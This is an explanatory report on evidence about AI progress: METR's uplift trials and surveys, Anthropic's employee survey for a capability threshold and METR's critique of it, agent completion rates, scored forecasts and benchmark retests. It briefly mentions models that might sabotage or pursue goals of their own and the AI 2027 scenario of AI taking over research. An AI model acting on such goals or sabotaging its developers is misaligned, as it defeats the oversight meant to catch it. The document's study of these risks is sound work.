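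METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Some programmers used AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves. Those who ran several at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

METR concluded that AI probably helped these programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much more. It based this view partly on conversations with participants, a kind of testimony its first trial had shown to be unreliable. However, a programmer's refusal to work without AI for $50 an hour is stronger evidence than an opinion.

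METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. In the pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants tried to make the same model-training script run faster. METR assigned them at random to either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because METR chose the task, participants could not withhold tasks on which AI helps most. But the pilot compared two models on a single task, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

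### Speed and value

METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable AI made their work, the median fell to between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

AI raises speed and value by different amounts because people change what they work on once AI makes some tasks faster. METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and the other 36 hours on ordinary work. Without AI, the same output would have taken 156 hours (36 plus 120), so a truthful answer to the question about speed is 3.9 times.

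Without AI, though, the person would have done 40 hours of ordinary work rather than spend three weeks on that website. If the website is worth as much to the employer as eight of those hours, the value of the week's work has risen from 40 hours to 44, or 1.1 times as much. Both answers are correct, but only the second approximates how much more the employer is getting. METR suspects that staff who answer Anthropic's surveys think about speed in the first way and so overstate how much AI adds.

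People also find value harder to judge. METR asked about it in three ways. It asked respondents how long equally valuable work would have taken them without AI. It also asked how many copies of themselves, all working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value would have remained without AI. METR meant the first and third questions to give matching answers, but they did not. A change of wording can move the median from 1.4 to 2, so a single figure from a staff survey needs a wide margin of error.

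METR's own employees reported smaller value gains than any other group in the survey. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about the 2025 trial and corrected for the bias it found. They may instead have overcorrected, or their work may offer fewer chances to use AI. If METR's explanation is right, people who know about the bias can partly allow for it, and their answers deserve more weight than those of enthusiasts.

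METR then looked closely at the seven people who had put their gain in value at ten times or more on at least two of the questions, and could not confirm any of their claims. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described agent abilities that did not match METR's experience. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought this showed greater output rather than greater value. The last two had given too little detail to judge.

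The respondents also put their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The 2025 figure matches what the programmers in the first trial had expected at the time, since taking 24% less time means working about 1.3 times as fast, but it does not match what METR measured in that trial. The two groups did different work, so the survey respondents may really have gained. Still, the agreement between the two groups' estimates shows that self-reports can stay consistent from one year to the next without being accurate.

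METR had few ways to check the rest. About 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may have had unusual experience of AI or strong views about it. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, which suggests that respondents believed the gains they reported. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because it had Claude guess the salaries and partly because employers receive most of the extra value.

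### Sixteen employees and a capability threshold

Anthropic's safety policy had a threshold for models that could fully replace a junior researcher working remotely for the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to argue that the model was unlikely to do harm by pursuing goals of its own. The company had earlier used automated tests of research skill to check whether models had reached the threshold. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, passed most of them. In one test, it made a piece of low-level code run 427 times faster. Anthropic had set the passing mark at 300 times, which it took to represent 40 hours of an expert's work.

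When a model scores high on short tasks, the tests can no longer rule out that it could do a research job for months, but they do not show that it could. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion primarily on a survey of 16 employees, according to its *System Card* (2026).

Anthropic asked employees whether the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that surrounds a model and manages its work). Judging what the model could not do was demanding because employees had to imagine how much better it would perform after improvements that nobody had made yet.

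At this stage, 11 of the 16 employees chose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and the other five, nearly a third, chose higher ones. Three thought that the model was likely to reach the standard with such improvements, and two thought that it could already do the job.

Anthropic contacted all five because several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one. For example, some doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different standard or became more pessimistic on reflection. The company then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

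The February risk report used the same survey to argue that the chance of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. When METR reviewed that argument, it saw the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, which Anthropic had not published, and learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but a missing answer should not be counted as a no. METR's original review listed this as a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented its evidence. An accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50%, four of them only after a follow-up, and that one gave no clear answer.

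Anthropic was open about the weakness of its case. It published the first split of 11, 3 and 2, described the case as "more tenuous than for any previous model", and expected that models could cross the threshold in the near future. It also wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, much as its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. The decision therefore mattered less than the threshold alone suggests. But the statement that none of the 16 believed it, taken alone, made the staff sound more certain than they were and the model look more clearly below the threshold than the evidence allowed.

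### What METR criticised, and why it agreed

METR's most serious objection to the survey's design was that the lowest answer covered too wide a range of probabilities. If all 16 employees had put the chance that a model could replace a junior researcher at 40%, Anthropic would have recorded the same result as if they had all put it at 1%, even though a 40% chance is far from very low risk. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* recommended adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people write in any percentage.

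They also thought the wording might have nudged people towards low answers. Employees read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs to the threshold decision. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". An employee who read this would know which answer the company expected and which would make more work for it.

The follow-ups had a similar weakness, because Anthropic went back only to people whose answers implied that the model was more capable. The correction could therefore only lower the count, and any misreadings among the other eleven went unnoticed. METR added that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form, but it rated this a minor problem and found no sign in the summaries it saw that Anthropic had pressured anyone.

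METR also rated the small sample as a minor problem. If 17% of Anthropic's technical staff had believed that the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would still have included none of them about 5% of the time. The company did not choose its respondents at random, so the margin of error is harder to estimate.

A larger survey with better wording would still depend on people's ability to judge, which METR doubted because of its 2025 trial. METR especially doubted that employees who had spent little time with a model could say how much more it might achieve with better tools. The trial does not show whether they would guess too high or too low. Its programmers overestimated a tool they were already using, whereas Anthropic's employees had to guess what their colleagues could get out of a model after three more months of work. People who know a tool mainly through its daily failures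 could easily guess too low.

The question may also have been too narrow to support Anthropic's conclusion. METR described a case in which AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people choose the direction of research. Every employee could then truthfully say that the model could not replace a researcher, even though AI progress might speed up enormously. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, because it assumed models would automate AI research before dangerous work in areas such as biology. METR thought the assumption was likely true but wanted to see an argument for it.

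METR nevertheless accepted that the risk was very low. By the time it finished its reviews in April 2026, the public had been using Opus 4.6 for more than two months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR had also run its own tests of the model. Anthropic had privately shared further material, including examples of the model's mistakes, and METR found this material useful but not sufficient. METR wrote that, on the published evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

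Much of what persuaded METR therefore did not exist when Anthropic made its judgment. The company seems to have been right about the model but too confident in its evidence. Nobody has shown that Anthropic understated what Opus 4.6 could do, although nearly all the flaws METR found in the survey's design would have biased the result toward understating it.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review but did not, and it removed nothing from the text. METR also wrote a second version, in which it assumed that Anthropic would correct its account of the missing answer.

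### Comparing Anthropic's surveys

Anthropic had run a similar, in some ways more careful, survey three months earlier for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes 18 employees, most of them among the company's 30 heaviest users of its coding tool, Claude Code. They spent more than two hours testing the model on their own research and took notes. Anthropic decided in advance that the results would be reassuring if fewer than half of the group believed the model could fully replace a junior researcher and the median estimate of the productivity boost was below three times. It set no such thresholds for the Opus 4.6 survey.

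| | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees surveyed | 18, mostly heavy users | 16, from a wider range of jobs |
| Median reported productivity gain | 100% | 100% |
| Mean reported productivity gain | 220% | 152% |
| Said it could replace an entry-level researcher | None, though two called it nearly a replacement | Five at first, none in Anthropic's final count |

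The better model appears in the table to have helped people less, probably because Anthropic surveyed different people. It chose a broader group in February because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. But it also acknowledged that people who seldom use a model are in a poor position to judge it. Either choice introduces a bias, and switching between them makes the two surveys almost useless for measuring progress.

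The choice of average also matters. The median gain of 100% means twice the output, well below the threefold mark Anthropic had set for Opus 4.5. The mean gain of 220% means 3.2 times the output, so the model would have failed this part of the test if Anthropic had used the mean. The median was the sounder choice, since a few very high answers can dominate the mean in a group this small. In the Opus 4.6 survey, answers ranged from 30% to 700%. If one person gave the highest answer, leaving it out lowers the mean from 152% to about 115%. METR's check of its seven extreme respondents is another reason to give such answers little weight.

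METR notes that Anthropic surveyed more people for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, polling 130 on the workplace messaging service Slack. This largely addresses the objection about sample size, but not the one about a bias that all the respondents share. METR advises defining the question more carefully, in terms of value, and asking managers or productivity researchers, who may have a better basis for an answer than individual workers.

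By autumn 2026 METR was using Anthropic's staff surveys as one source among several. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's evaluators also interviewed about 15 employees and examined performance data, computing power and staffing before estimating that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier pace. The median employee had also claimed doubled productivity in February, but neither figure confirms the other, because the employees were judging their own output and METR was judging how fast the models improved.

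### Counting finished tasks instead

A developer can record what AI gets done instead of asking people to imagine their work without it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) includes, among other measures, the share of research tasks that the company's agents completed after researchers handed them over. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents finished 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without human help.

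The results varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a model during training, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models for users). An employee's overall estimate, such as "twice as productive", would rarely reveal a difference that large. A developer that knows about it can see where people are still essential.

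Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so this measure has a version of the problem that spoiled METR's second trial. Suppose they delegate equal numbers of monitoring and inference jobs, and agents complete 79% of the monitoring jobs and 25% of the inference jobs. The overall share is 52%. If researchers learn from experience and make three-quarters of the jobs monitoring, the share rises to about 65% even though the agents have not improved. Growing trust could instead lead researchers to hand over harder jobs each month. More jobs would then fail, and the share would understate how much the agents had improved. Outsiders can read a rising share as progress only if they also know how the mix of tasks has changed.

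Agents can also complete tasks without saving time. For example, a researcher might have ten tasks that would each take three hours by hand, or 30 hours in all. If the researcher gives them all to agents, which complete 46% on average, the remaining 5.4 tasks take 16.2 hours by hand. If explaining each of the ten tasks and checking the result takes half an hour, the total is 21.2 hours and the researcher works about 1.4 times as fast. If this takes an hour and a half per task, the total is 31.2 hours and the agents have slowed the researcher down.

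The second case resembles that of the programmers in METR's 2025 trial, who spent part of their time instructing AI and cleaning up its output. Agents are now far more capable, and even a failed attempt may produce something useful. But if a developer publishes completion rates without the hours its staff spend supervising the agents, readers can't tell whether the agents save time.

OpenAI had reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks on which agents worked for four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention (Fortune, 2026). Those hours are the agents' running time, while the two to four hours in the November figures are the time a person would take, so the two results do not describe the same tasks. OpenAI also said in September that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what researchers delegated. A completion rate covers only delegated work,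 and the researchers were still choosing what to research themselves.

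## Scored forecasts of AI progress by insiders and outsiders

Anyone can check whether a model reached a stated score by a stated date, whereas employees have no way to verify how long their work would have taken without AI. Scored forecasts therefore let us compare more directly the judgments of people who build AI, people who study it and people who are simply good at forecasting. Researchers have scored only a few sets of these forecasts, and developers' staff seldom appear in them as a separate group.

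### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people in 2022. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology. Others were superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts but usually no special knowledge of the subject. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to AI achievements that later happened.

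| What happened | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Better language models raised all these scores together, so the four results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

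Specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, but specialists did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

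Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, but this made their forecasts more accurate only in AI. Perhaps the AI experts knew something the superforecasters didn't, or perhaps people tend to expect a lot from the field they choose, and AI happened to be the one that progressed quickly. Four related results are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, and the rules do well on both. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still no more accurate than the trend rule.

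Accuracy on these questions also barely correlated with people's views on the risk of human extinction or other long-term catastrophes. Predicting benchmark scores well may therefore be no reason to trust someone more on whether AI is safe.

### Panels that include AI company staff

The tournament's AI experts did not necessarily work for developers. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) deliberately recruited people who did. Their final sample had 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy researchers, 69 economists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed it.

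Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it handles almost all of those that would take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 12.6% probability, economists 14.0%, AI experts about 16% and the public 18.1%.

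Karger and colleagues pooled the industry staff and the policy researchers as "AI experts" for most of their analysis, so the results don't show how far the 27 industry staff differed from everyone else. If the industry staff were much more optimistic than the economists, the policy researchers' forecasts must have offset most of that difference in the pooled results.

The pooled AI experts did differ from economists about how powerful AI would affect the economy. If AI progress is rapid, they expected US growth of 5.3% a year in the late 2040s, while economists expected 3.5%. Without that assumption, every group's median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.4% or 2.5%. The experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. Working at a developer gives someone little special information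 about those effects, and none of these economic forecasts can be scored before 2030.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecasts nearer events, and AI progress has already exceeded some of its forecasts. The panel also includes industry staff, but its published highlights combine their forecasts with those of academics and policy researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

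The four-year error makes the forecast look worse than it was, because the test was small. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the set then contained only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them. With 15 problems, each additional one solved raises the score by almost seven percentage points.

In a later round, between April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters predicted METR's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that a model completes 80% of the time. The best published figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters expected 3.5. On May 8, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before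 it closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already most of the increase the panel had expected over eight months.

In 2022 the superforecasters were more doubtful about AI than the experts, but by spring 2026 they expected faster progress. Their median date for eight-hour tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. Their median date for human-level AI, by a demanding definition, was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. Specialists do not always expect faster progress than generalists, and a ranking of the groups from 2022 may be out of date.

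### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

Two more sets of scored forecasts come from people who already thought AI might soon transform the world. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, most with a few years of experience in AI, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Question | Near the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
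| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

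The forecasters predicted benchmark results well, though some forecasts were too high and others too low. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench, partly because they knew that developers train models specifically for it. Within this fairly optimistic group, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no better at predicting the next year than people who expected it later.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' dangers. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the probability and the result, counting an event that happens as 1, so lower scores are better. The median forecasts averaged 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would have scored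 by answering 50% every time.

Epoch AI thinks some outside respondents made forecasts that were too low for both biological risk and Cybench, partly because they overestimated OpenAI's incentive to hide dangerous abilities. On biological risk, respondents' larger error was doubting that AI could give novices meaningful help.

The other record is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that describes a takeover of AI research by AI systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, co-wrote it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. A change that takes 12 months in the scenario would take about 18 months at 65% of the pace and 16 months at 75%.

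That figure depends on several choices. When Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged predictions within each category, they got between 58% and 66%. When they counted every prediction equally, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory from Lifland and Kokotajlo's model, but only 0.66 times the pace of a curve they had published by mistake. They also marked AI's contribution to research as behind schedule, mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of where it stood in early 2025.

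The forecasters graded their own predictions, with many choices about how to do so, which could easily have biased the grade in their favor. But their headline grade was the harsher one, and they published a spreadsheet of every prediction and result. The scenario overestimated the speed of progress, though by less than many readers thought at the time. But it slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, forecasting $18 billion a year when the actual figure was about $20 billion.

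### Dated predictions by company leaders

Company leaders mostly make predictions in interviews and essays, where nobody agrees in advance how to grade them. Among the people who have graded these predictions, Ryan Greenblatt explains his reasoning most fully, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) sets out criteria for each verdict and uses two AI models to check it. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) scores predictions out of ten using looser criteria, so its verdicts deserve less weight.

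| Prediction | Deadline | Outcome | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI, Tesla), May 2024: artificial general intelligence "next year" | End of 2025 | Missed | Intelligibberish |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025: agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Missed, or partly right | AI Forecast Ledger (missed); Intelligibberish (4 out of 10) |
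| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025: "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | June to September 2025 | Missed | Redwood Research and AI Forecast Ledger; Amodei disagreed |
| Amodei, same interview: AI may be "writing essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Roughly true at Anthropic, by its own account | An Anthropic employee |
| Altman, October 2025: an "automated AI research intern" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's account | OpenAI |
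| Musk, late 2025: hundreds of Tesla robotaxis in several cities without safety drivers | End of 2026 | Far behind in March 2026 | Intelligibberish |
| Anthropic, March 2025: "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open | Nobody yet |

Outsiders who judged the settled predictions in this table found misses or, at best, partial success. For each of the two clear successes, the only source is the company that made the prediction. These successes may be real, but outsiders have not confirmed them.

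Whether Amodei's prediction about code came true depends partly on whose code he meant, which he did not say. If he meant code written by all the world's programmers, he was clearly wrong. Greenblatt generously assumed that he meant Anthropic's, and estimated that seven months later AI was writing about half of the lines that the company merged into its shared code. Some teams had reached 90%. If single-use scripts are included, the company-wide figure may also have been close to 90%.

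That October, Amodei told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. Asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he said it was true "on many teams" but not uniformly. News stories repeated the first answer. Greenblatt's estimate rests partly on private conversations with employees. He was less troubled by the bold forecast than by Amodei's failure to admit that it was wrong.

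Amodei's forecast was not wildly wrong, however. Greenblatt read "three to six months" as a 65% chance within six months, which leaves a 35% chance of it taking longer, as it did. A forecaster who had given that outcome 75% would have scored better by log₂(0.75/0.35), or about 1.1 bits. A one-bit advantage means having given twice the probability to what happened. Greenblatt guessed that his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by about 1.1 bits.

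Amodei's bolder prediction, that AI would write "essentially all" code, did better than his more cautious one. In January 2026, ten months after the interview, Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated, as Fortune (2026) reported. Seven months later, though, Anthropic formally said that Claude wrote a large majority of its production code. That could mean 98%, which would count as "essentially all", or 80%, which would not. Greenblatt had asked Anthropic to publish a defined measure in a system card, where false statements are harder to make.

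Amodei had also said only that this "may" happen, and a prediction with "may" in it is hard to prove wrong. Suppose a leader says that ten things may happen and three of them do. The leader was well calibrated if "may" meant 30%, but badly overconfident if it meant 80%. Readers usually cannot tell which was meant, and headline writers tend to drop the word.

Altman's forecast about agents is hedged in the same way, and its target is even vaguer. By September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent was earning money at a rate of more than $500 million a year, according to a company announcement that Lifland and Kokotajlo quote. Programmers were handing agents whole tasks, so agents had arguably joined the workforce. But Intelligibberish cites data from Gartner, a research firm, that 74% of companies still struggled to take AI beyond small trials. Altman was roughly right about what agents could do,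 but he expected their effects too soon.

OpenAI's "research intern" was at least a public goal with a target month. Altman warned that "we may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had succeeded. A month later, its agents still could not finish most two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Research groups would differ on whether they would be happy with a human intern like that. Outsiders will need a clearer test to judge the goal's next stage, a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

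Musk's record leaves less room for interpretation because it can be checked by counting cars. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* for October 2025 reports that by March 2026 Tesla had expanded its Austin service area to 245 square miles but had only four to eight cars running unsupervised there. To meet the deadline, Tesla would have had to increase that number many times over and expand to more cities in nine months.

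None of this gives a reliable hit rate for company leaders. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its 11 forecasts by September 2026, and only one of those five had come true. But it collects the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be bolder than average. The correct forecast came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the AI companies, who had bet that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025.

### Were leaders closer than everyone else?

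Leaders' missed deadlines look less bad when compared with other people's forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts over 18 months and concluded that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, while AI experts expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters and the public expected even slower progress. He wrote that things leaders expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18.

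His evidence includes his own errors. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but people used it for 5.7%.

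The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. He credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted the progress. The critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". It is the clearest correct forecast by anyone who had run an AI company, although Schmidt had left Google years before he made it.

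Todd's choice of questions favours his conclusion in some ways. Several of the forecasts had a deadline of December 2026, but he scored them in October. He could mark a forecast as too slow as soon as AI passed it, but he could not mark one as too fast until the deadline, so any count taken before then will contain too many underestimates. For instance, his own revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 looked too high, but he could not yet count it as a miss.

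FrontierMath scores, programming test results, time horizons and even revenue also tend to rise together when models improve, so the list provides less independent evidence than its length suggests. The most optimistic forecasters will score best after 18 months of unusually fast progress, whether or not they had good reasons for their optimism.

The forecasts of leaders and panels are also not directly comparable, because panel members answered fixed questions with numbers, while leaders mostly chose their own subjects and words. Amodei's forecast about code fits the rule of six to 18 months fairly well, but Musk's forecast of general intelligence by 2025 does not. The evidence that most outsiders' forecasts were too slow is strong, because several panels and surveys agree on it. The evidence that leaders' forecasts were only slightly too fast is much weaker, because it depends on which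 leaders and statements one includes.

### Why benchmarks and adoption give different results

If leaders foresee benchmark results better than outsiders, it may be partly because they see models before release and decide what to train them for. Benchmark forecasts also have a statistical advantage over product deadlines, because a record needs only one success by any developer, while a deadline depends on the company that set it. Suppose five developers each have an independent 40% chance of reaching some score by December. There is a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) that at least one will succeed, but any one developer that promised to do so would probably be late. Real developers' results are positively correlated, so the gap is smaller in practice. Leaders can still be right about the field while being late with their own products, as people who plan projects usually are.

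Outsiders made a more mechanical error. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. He had also expected benchmark scores to rise by adding points, but low scores tend to multiply. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, a similar step from 10% would take it to 20%, so a forecaster who adds the same two points and expects 12% will be much too low. Scores can't keep multiplying near the top of the scale, and forecasts for SWE-bench were too high partly because forecasters expected it to reach its ceiling sooner.

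Adoption depends on people outside the AI companies. Customers have to buy the system, connect it to their records, check its work and reorganise jobs around it, sometimes with a regulator's permission. A leader who has watched a model do a job in the laboratory can easily overlook these steps when forecasting. Karger and colleagues told their respondents to forecast AI's capabilities separately from its adoption, since rules, social norms and technical problems could delay adoption for years. Several self-driving companies made very confident forecasts between 2017 and 2022, and some have since closed or given up.

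However, adoption has been faster than expected on some measures. In the 2025 survey, even people who expected rapid progress underestimated the AI companies' revenue by almost half. Spending on AI and its use at work both grew faster than most forecasters expected, while its effects on GDP and employment stayed small, as most of them had predicted. One possible reason is that a company can buy a subscription in minutes but may need years to change what it produces.

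Public opinion and politics are even harder to forecast. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that its technical predictions held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents, but that most of its political and cultural predictions did not. Forecasters can extend a straight line on a graph to predict computing power and test scores, but they have no equivalent graph for elections. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected about three times as much public concern about technology as there was.

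One disagreement about adoption will be a fairer test of leaders and panels. Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median respondent in every group expected only a small fall in the share of Americans in the labour force by 2030, about what an ageing population would cause anyway. Official statistics, which neither AI companies nor forecasters compile, will show who was closer.

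## Independent retests of developers' capability claims

Outsiders can rerun a benchmark as soon as they have access to the model, whereas they can't check a forecast for 2030 until that year. On one widely used science test, their results have closely matched what developers reported. In the best-known disputes, the published number seems to have been a real result, but it came from a different version of the model, a more generous test or the best of many tries.

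### Eight models on one science test

Epoch AI compared scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions that are hard even for experts. It used the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
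| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

GPT-5's two scores differ by 1.2 points, or 0.55 standard errors (1.2/2.2). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 59% of the time. Epoch AI counted a gap as significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, a threshold of 1.96 standard errors. None of the eight gaps came close to that threshold, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

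The comparison rules out large exaggerations but not small ones. OpenAI could have reported 88.8% for GPT-5 without the gap becoming statistically significant, because 1.96 standard errors is 4.3 points. If a developer had added three points to its true score, a test with a standard error of 2.2 points would have detected it about 28% of the time, and one with a standard error of 3.2 points about 16% of the time.

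In practice the test was probably even less sensitive. Most of the standard error seems to come from which questions the benchmark happens to contain. For DeepSeek R1, 198 questions give an error of √(0.717 × 0.283 / 198), or 3.2 points, which matches the table. But the developer and Epoch AI used the same questions, so an easy selection would raise both scores. Comparing the answers question by question would remove most of this error and detect smaller gaps, but outsiders would need the developers' individual answers.

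The developers' scores may be slightly high. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average gap was 1.1 points. This excludes Mistral's figure, which came from a third party whose result the company endorsed. If each score were equally likely to be above or below Epoch AI's, six or more of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time. The gap may also arise because developers know which prompts and settings suit their own models. If they did overstate these scores, it was by too little to matter to most customers.

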